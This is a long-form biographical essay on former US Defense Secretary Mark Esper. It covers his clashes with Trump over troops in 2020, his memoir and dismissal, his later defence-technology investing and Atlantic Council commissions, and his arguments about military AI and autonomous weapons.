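There is better evidence for Esper's claim that the military did not clear the park. He testified in July that the Guard had stayed in place as a backup and had not fired rubber bullets or chemical agents. Some of the confusion arose because Guardsmen had lent law enforcement officers riot shields marked "military police". Neither Esper nor Milley could say who had ordered the clearance. Adam Smith, the committee's Democratic chairman, found that hard to believe, given the size of the decision, and Esper replied that he had never asked.

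Several retired senior officers criticised Esper for taking part, and Milley publicly apologised for his own presence. Asked on 3 June whether he regretted going, Esper said only that he tried to stay out of politics and was sometimes "not as successful". By 2022 he was blunter, telling the January 6 committee that it had been inappropriate for him to be there. He also said in an interview with Ottesen, in *Mark Esper on Trump*, that he and Milley had realised on the way that "we've been duped".

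### The public refusal

Late on 1 June, Esper asked his staff to draft a message to the whole department. In the memo, which went out the next day, he reminded personnel that their oath to the Constitution committed them to protecting free speech and peaceful assembly. He issued it before Milley and the service chiefs sent their own, so that any anger from the White House would fall on him.

On 3 June Esper went further, telling reporters that active-duty forces should enforce the law only as a last resort, in "the most urgent and dire of situations", and that the country was not in one. He added, "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act." The full statement is in the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Esper Addresses Reporters Regarding Civil Unrest*.

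By his own account, the White House summoned him at once. Trump yelled at him and accused him of taking away the president's authority to invoke the act. Esper pushed a transcript of his remarks across the table. He had no legal power to remove that authority, but he told the January 6 committee that he "was not inclined to disabuse him of that notion".

Trump never invoked the act, and troops near Washington began going home on 4 June. Esper believes his statement ended the idea of using active-duty forces. It may have helped, but the capital was also becoming calmer, which removed the main reason for sending them. Trump kept pressing through the summer for Guard deployments to Portland and Seattle, which Esper opposed.

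The episode also made the Army more cautious. In mid-June Esper, Milley, Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy and the commander of the D.C. Guard met to discuss what had gone wrong. According to the House January 6 Committee's final report, McCarthy became convinced that any change to the Guard's mission in the city should require approval from him or, in some cases, the Secretary of Defense.

### Germany, Confederate names and Afghanistan

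Esper yielded more to Trump over Germany. In 2020 Trump ordered nearly 12,000 of the roughly 35,000 American troops there to leave, complaining that Germany spent too little on defence. Esper had put off such demands for months, but he then told the military's European Command to design a withdrawal that would also strengthen NATO and deter Russia. The resulting plan moved some of the troops to other allied countries. In public Esper defended the plan as strategic, while admitting that Trump's anger had "accelerated" it. President Biden halted it in February 2021.

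Esper resisted Trump more quietly over Confederate symbols. He supported renaming Army bases that honoured Confederate generals, but Trump refused. In July 2020 Esper issued a memo listing the flags that people could fly on military property. The list left out the Confederate flag without naming it, which avoided a direct argument with Trump. It also excluded other flags, including the Pride flag, and LGBTQ groups objected. That autumn he reportedly helped congressional committees write a provision to rename the bases. Congress passed it in the annual defence bill and overrode Trump's veto.

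In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw from Afghanistan within 14 months if the Taliban met certain conditions. In October Trump tweeted that the remaining troops should be home by Christmas. Esper reportedly replied with a classified memo in which he and the military commanders unanimously recommended keeping 4,500 troops in Afghanistan until the Taliban did more to meet the conditions. On 17 November, eight days after Trump fired Esper, the administration announced a cut to 2,500.

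### Dismissal

Esper wrote a resignation letter two days after the 3 November election, before the winner was clear. But on 9 November, Trump tweeted that he had "terminated" Esper and that Christopher Miller, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, would become acting secretary.

Esper testified that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, told him around lunchtime that he was being fired and that he had not been loyal enough to the president. Esper answered that his oath was to the Constitution. He suspected several causes, most notably the dispute over the Insurrection Act. No president had previously fired a defense secretary after losing an election, according to Audacy's *Former Pentagon chief Mark Esper drops lawsuit over memoir*. Trump then put loyalists into other leading Pentagon posts while he disputed the election result.

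### A Sacred Oath

In May 2021, Esper submitted the manuscript of his memoir, *A Sacred Oath*, for the security review that the Pentagon requires of former officials so that it can remove classified information. Reviewers wanted cuts on about 60 pages, and Esper sued on 28 November (DW, *Ex-Defense Secretary Mark Esper sues the Pentagon*, 2021). The Biden administration was running the Pentagon by then, so the cuts were not an attempt by Trump's appointees to protect him.

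Esper dropped the suit in February 2022. His lawyer, Mark Zaid, said the Pentagon had reversed its position on "the overwhelming majority" of the disputed material and that the rest was not central to the book, according to Military Times' *Former Pentagon chief Mark Esper drops lawsuit over memoir* (2022). The outcome suggests the reviewers had classified too much. It does not show whether the conversations in the book took place, because reviewers check for secrets, not accuracy.

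Esper's memoir came out in May 2022 and became a bestseller. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, who had published his own critical memoir, called it "a work of history" in the Wall Street Journal. Most of the attention went to the private conversations it recounts, and the evidence for these varies a good deal.

One of the memoir's better-supported claims is that Trump wanted to recall and court-martial two retired commanders who had criticised him, Stanley McChrystal and William McRaven. Milley told the January 6 committee that he had opposed Trump's suggestion of recalling retired generals who spoke out, Army Times reported in *5 takeaways from what defense leaders told the Jan. 6 committee* (2023). Milley testified in November 2021, six months before the memoir appeared.

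Esper's best-known claim has weaker support. He wrote that at the 1 June meeting Trump asked about the protesters, "Can't you just shoot them? Just shoot them in the legs or something?" Trump denied it. The reporter Michael Bender had described similar remarks in a 2021 book, but he relied on unnamed sources, so his account may not be independent confirmation. The Intercept wrote that Trump had asked Esper to have troops open fire. Esper's own account differs slightly, in that Trump put the question to Milley, nobody took it up, and the argument about deploying troops resumed.

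Esper is the main source for other stories. He wrote that Trump asked at least twice about secretly firing missiles at drug laboratories in Mexico. He also wrote that Stephen Miller, a White House adviser, wanted 250,000 troops on the southern border, and that Miller proposed dipping the severed head of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in pig's blood as a warning to other terrorists. Miller denied the al-Baghdadi story.

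### Whether he should have resigned or spoken earlier

Even before these events, some people called Esper "Yesper" for agreeing too readily with Trump. His critics' best evidence is the House hearing of July 2020, though they could also cite the church walk and the Germany plan. In his opening remarks, Smith asked what conversations the Pentagon had held with the White House about Trump's threat to use active-duty troops. Esper's opening statement did not mention that Trump had wanted 10,000 of them in Washington. The Intercept also noted that Esper kept Trump's question about shooting protesters from Congress, and then from voters before the election.

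Smith had made it easier for Esper to stay silent by conceding that no witness could publicly call the president's decisions wrong. Still, Esper had told senators at his 2019 confirmation hearing that he would resign if Trump pressed him to do something illegal, immoral or unethical. He could argue that this did not oblige him to resign, because Trump asked about shooting people but never ordered it.

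Esper defends his decision not to resign by arguing that only the president and the Secretary of Defense can deploy American forces, so who replaced him mattered more than his own reputation. He told Ottesen that resigning would have made him "the hero for 48 hours" and given a loyalist months in the job before the election. He said he had consulted Colin Powell, the former secretary of state and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and several of his own predecessors, and that they all told him to stay and "make him fire you".

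His strongest evidence is what happened after his dismissal. The administration quickly made the troop cut in Afghanistan that he had opposed and ordered troops out of Somalia. He also cited reporters who told him that within 48 hours Trump had called a meeting about a possible attack on Iran. No attack followed before Trump left office, which suggests that Esper was not the only person restraining him. But the Afghan decision shows that changing the secretary could change policy within days.

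This is a fairly good argument for staying, and staying probably required silence, since Trump would have fired him for revealing the conversations. The silence fits less well with another reason he gave Ottesen. He had wanted to last until the election because "the American people should decide these things", yet they voted without knowing what he knew about 1 June.

The argument also stopped applying on 9 November 2020, when Esper was dismissed and no longer had a post to protect. In January 2021 he joined other former defense secretaries in a public warning against involving the military in the election dispute, but he did not give his account of the shooting remark until his book. The security review explains some of that delay, but not the six months he took to submit the manuscript after his dismissal.

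## Investor, adviser and commentator since 2020

Eight weeks after Trump dismissed him, Esper signed a public letter with every other living former defense secretary. The ten men, Republicans and Democrats, wrote in the Washington Post on 3 January 2021 that the armed forces had no role in settling the election, and that involving them would lead into "dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional territory". They did not name Trump, as Burns (2021) noted for the Associated Press, but they said the time for questioning the results had passed. The signers included Jim Mattis and Chuck Hagel, Esper's old boss in the Senate. Esper's signature carried some extra weight because he had run the Pentagon until November and had argued with Trump the previous June about using troops at home. Three days later, Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol.

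### Epirus and Red Cell Partners

In May 2021, six months after Esper left government, the start-up Epirus announced that he had joined its board (Epirus, 2021). The company was developing a weapon that disables drones by hitting their electronics with high-powered microwaves. In 2019 Esper had refused Senator Warren's request that he take no pay from defence contractors for four years after leaving government.

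In April 2022, Esper joined Red Cell Partners, a Washington investment firm founded by Epirus's executive chairman, Grant Verstandig. He became a partner and chairman of its national security practice. His job was to invest in and build companies in fields such as defence, cybersecurity and space, according to Army Times' *Esper joins venture capital firm Red Cell* (2022). He still chairs the practice, and Red Cell Partners' *Honorable Mark T. Esper* now also lists him as a director and managing partner.

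Unlike most venture capital firms, Red Cell Partners starts many of its companies itself. Its investment committee funds an idea, the firm builds a company around it, and the company raises its first outside money an average of 16 months later. In August 2026 Red Cell counted 15 companies created this way and 12 launched publicly. Together, the firm and its companies had raised $600 million. Many of the companies work in health care and have little to do with defence.

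In December 2022, DEFCON AI named Esper and Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary of defense, to its board. Red Cell had started the company that year to help the military plan how to move people and supplies despite enemy disruption. The company's software combines simulation with AI agents so that planners can prepare for disruptions, according to Red Cell Partners' *DEFCON AI*. The software could be used in a war with China, when the United States would probably have to move large numbers of troops and a lot of equipment into the Pacific. Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* (2023) reports that the company signed a $5 million contract with the Air Force in November 2022.

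The practice has also started DeployX, which tries to move inventions from research laboratories to the Pentagon faster, and Claros, a power-delivery company that Navitas Semiconductor bought in October 2026. It has backed Epirus, the augmented-reality company Red 6, and Valinor, which supports technologists building products for the defence market. In *National Security*, Red Cell Partners complains that the Pentagon relies too much on five large contractors, which account for 36 per cent of its contract spending and include Raytheon's parent company.

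Esper therefore has a financial interest in the military buying more commercial technology, especially from new companies. He may also have a stake in the older contractors, since Raytheon was due to start paying his deferred compensation after November 2022.

His financial interest doesn't fully explain his opinions, because he already wanted the Pentagon to follow industry's lead when he was in office. But earlier, as Raytheon's lobbyist, he opposed limiting the Army's intelligence network to commercial products. At both Raytheon and Red Cell, his position on commercial technology has suited his employer.

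### The commission on adopting commercial technology

Esper is also a distinguished fellow at the McCain Institute, which lists him as distinguished chair of West Point's Modern War Institute. He is a member of the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum. His most substantial work of this kind has been for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where he sits on the board and has helped to lead two commissions on how the Pentagon buys technology.

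The first, the Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption, began in 2022. Esper chaired it with Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary. They signed the foreword to its final report but did not write the report. *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption Interim Report* (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, 2023) first set out the commission's ten recommendations. *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption Final Report* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024) repeated them and added case studies and a list of what the government had done by then.

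In the foreword, Esper and James wrote that the country had an "innovation adoption problem". American companies invent plenty of useful technology, but the Pentagon is slow to buy it. Its buying process dates from when it was the largest funder of research and development in the world. By 2020 the whole federal government paid for less than a fifth of American research and development. Officials still write a detailed requirement, request a budget and then sign a contract, and too often the equipment that arrives meets a requirement more than ten years old. A start-up with a working prototype can run out of money before it gets a production contract, a gap known as the "valley of death".

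Four of the recommendations show what the commission wanted to change:

- Five acquisition offices would manage related programmes as a single portfolio, so that they could move money to whichever product worked best.
- The Pentagon and Congress would merge small budget lines. The investment budget had more than 1,700 lines, nearly 700 of them under $20 million, and the commission wanted at least 200 fewer each year for three years.
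- For most larger transfers between programmes, the Pentagon would notify Congress and give it 30 days to object. Under the existing rules it needed approval first.
- The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology companies, would report directly to the deputy secretary of defense.

The commission also asked for a $250 million fund to support companies between a successful demonstration and a contract. Such a fund might help young companies like DEFCON AI.

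The budget proposals would give officials more freedom and Congress less control. Lawmakers had some reason to be wary, since Senate appropriators had complained in 2019 that the Army under Esper was ending programmes without telling them first. The 30-day window was a reasonable compromise, but a committee would have to spot a bad transfer quickly among many others.

McNamara and colleagues counted six of the ten recommendations as implemented, fully or in part, by November 2023. That may be generous, because much of their list was provisions in House and Senate bills that had not yet become law. House appropriators, for example, had proposed a $1 billion fund for the Defense Innovation Unit to run. The defense secretary had already made the unit report directly to him, a step higher than the commission had asked for. In September 2023 the Navy chose its office for integrated warfare systems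 to test the portfolio model, and cited the commission. That citation is the best evidence of the commission's own influence, because a separate commission created by Congress was recommending similar budget changes at the time.

### The commission on software-defined warfare

The Atlantic Council launched the second commission on 8 December 2023, with Esper, Christine Fox and Purdue University president Mung Chiang as co-chairs (Atlantic Council, 2023). Software-defined warfare means improving armed forces mainly by updating their software. For instance, an update might let an old aircraft share targets with a new drone, without the need to wait for a replacement aircraft.

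The *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare Final Report* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) argued that the Pentagon still treats software too much like hardware. The armed forces often develop systems separately, with custom software that cannot easily exchange data, and typically do not test the links until a large exercise. Congress also provides separate money for developing, buying and maintaining equipment. This makes sense for a ship, but a software update can fix a fault and add a new ability at once, so it does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

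The report made nine recommendations. It called for the Pentagon to buy commercial software by default and make officials justify anything custom-built. Federal law already requires the department to prefer commercial products, but the report found that the department's culture favours building its own. Under the recommendations, officials could use any of the three kinds of funding for software. Most software would skip the Joint Staff's formal process for approving military requirements, which was too slow for programs that change every few weeks. The Pentagon would also modernise its testing, with better simulations and a way to send results from the field back to developers.

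In a hypothetical example, the 101st Airborne, Esper's old division, is looking for software that recognises targets. Its leaders ask the Pentagon's AI office and the Army what already exists. They find language models trained to suggest courses of action and infrared images ready for training AI, and build on both.

The authors interviewed more than seventy people and took sole responsibility for the analysis, but many of the commission's members had a commercial interest in the subject. The industry commissioners included executives from Lockheed Martin, Scale AI and the drone maker Skydio, and two of the three co-chairs, Esper and Fox, had been on DEFCON AI's board a year before the commission started. The recommendation to buy commercial software by default might still be right. Its main risk is that the military comes to depend on a supplier who controls the code and the price of updates.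 The report tries to limit that risk by calling for open standards and interchangeable parts.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy moved toward the commission's position on commercial technology, but not on testing. The commission wanted to speed up testing by investing in it, whereas Hegseth treated it as a possible obstacle.

### China and the AI race

In a March 2025 op-ed about the software report, Esper, Chiang and Fox argued that collecting, processing and acting on data faster than an enemy would be critical in future wars, according to the Atlantic Council's *Chiang, Esper, and Fox published in DefenseNews and C4ISRNET on software-defined warfare* (2025). Esper mainly had China in mind. He told Semafor in 2023 that the United States needed to "get there first" in AI and then dominate it, and that Beijing was outspending Washington on AI by three to one.

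The same article cited Scale AI's estimate that China's armed forces spent 1 to 2 per cent of their budget on AI and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Scale sells AI to the government, so it had a reason to make the gap look large. But the American figure fits the Pentagon's budget request for 2021, in which $0.8 billion for AI was about 0.1 per cent of the total. Esper was secretary when the Pentagon made that request, so he was partly criticising a pattern of spending he had helped to set.

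Esper's view of the AI race shifted a little. As secretary, he said that the first country to master AI would keep its edge for years, and he said much the same when he joined Epirus. By 2023 he expected "an ongoing race for dominance" that would last decades. The later view is easier to defend, and if rivals can keep catching up, a country loses less by taking time to test its systems properly.

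### Autonomous weapons and the young infantryman

Esper discussed the use of AI in war again at an Axios event in Washington in March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran. Skydio, whose executive had sat on the software commission, sponsored the event. Esper said American forces seemed to be achieving their military objectives, but that the political objectives were unclear and the war could go on for some time. He didn't know whether the military was using AI and hoped it had "the latest, greatest" available. Two months later the head of the Pentagon's AI office confirmed to Congress that the military was using AI to help strike targets.

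He then turned to autonomous systems. He acknowledged that people worry about civilian casualties, but asked, if such a system turns out to be less likely to kill a civilian than a 19-year-old infantryman, "why not employ that tool?" On this view, the number of civilian deaths is what matters, and it would be wrong to keep using soldiers who kill more civilians just because the soldiers are human. The view has some merit, because a frightened soldier may shoot for fear of dying if he waits, while an army can accept the loss of a machine that holds its fire.

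The argument also goes further than his 2020 statement that AI should support human decision-makers and not replace them. He may not have meant to drop that rule, since "autonomous" can also describe systems that a human supervises. But he now seemed to be judging the options by which does less harm, and a machine that decides for itself could meet that standard.

It is hard to find out whether it does. A soldier's record comes from real combat, where armies often don't know exactly whom they have killed. The machine's record would come largely from tests, in places and against behaviour that the testers chose, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for will behave differently. A fault in the software is also present in every copy, while one soldier's bad judgment affects only the people near him.

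Even an accurate comparison could mislead. Suppose infantry kill a civilian in 2 of every 100 engagements and an autonomous system does so in 1 of every 100. If commanders use the system five times as often, because it puts no soldiers at risk, it will kill five civilians for every two that the infantry would have killed.

Esper's own commission had given another reason for caution a year earlier, when McNamara and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon's ability to test AI and autonomous systems quickly and thoroughly lagged "far behind" what it needed. Spending may soon grow much faster than that ability. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from $225 million in 2026, according to a Senate remark quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The speaker added that the department was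 combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its directive on such weapons was designed for.

The comparison with a young infantryman is also rather convenient, because the real alternative to a weapon that fires on its own is often one that finds the target and waits for a person to approve the shot, like the tank Esper described in 2019. To justify removing that person, the Pentagon would have to show that the approval makes the results worse or takes too long, which is much harder than showing that software makes fewer mistakes than a frightened teenage infantryman.
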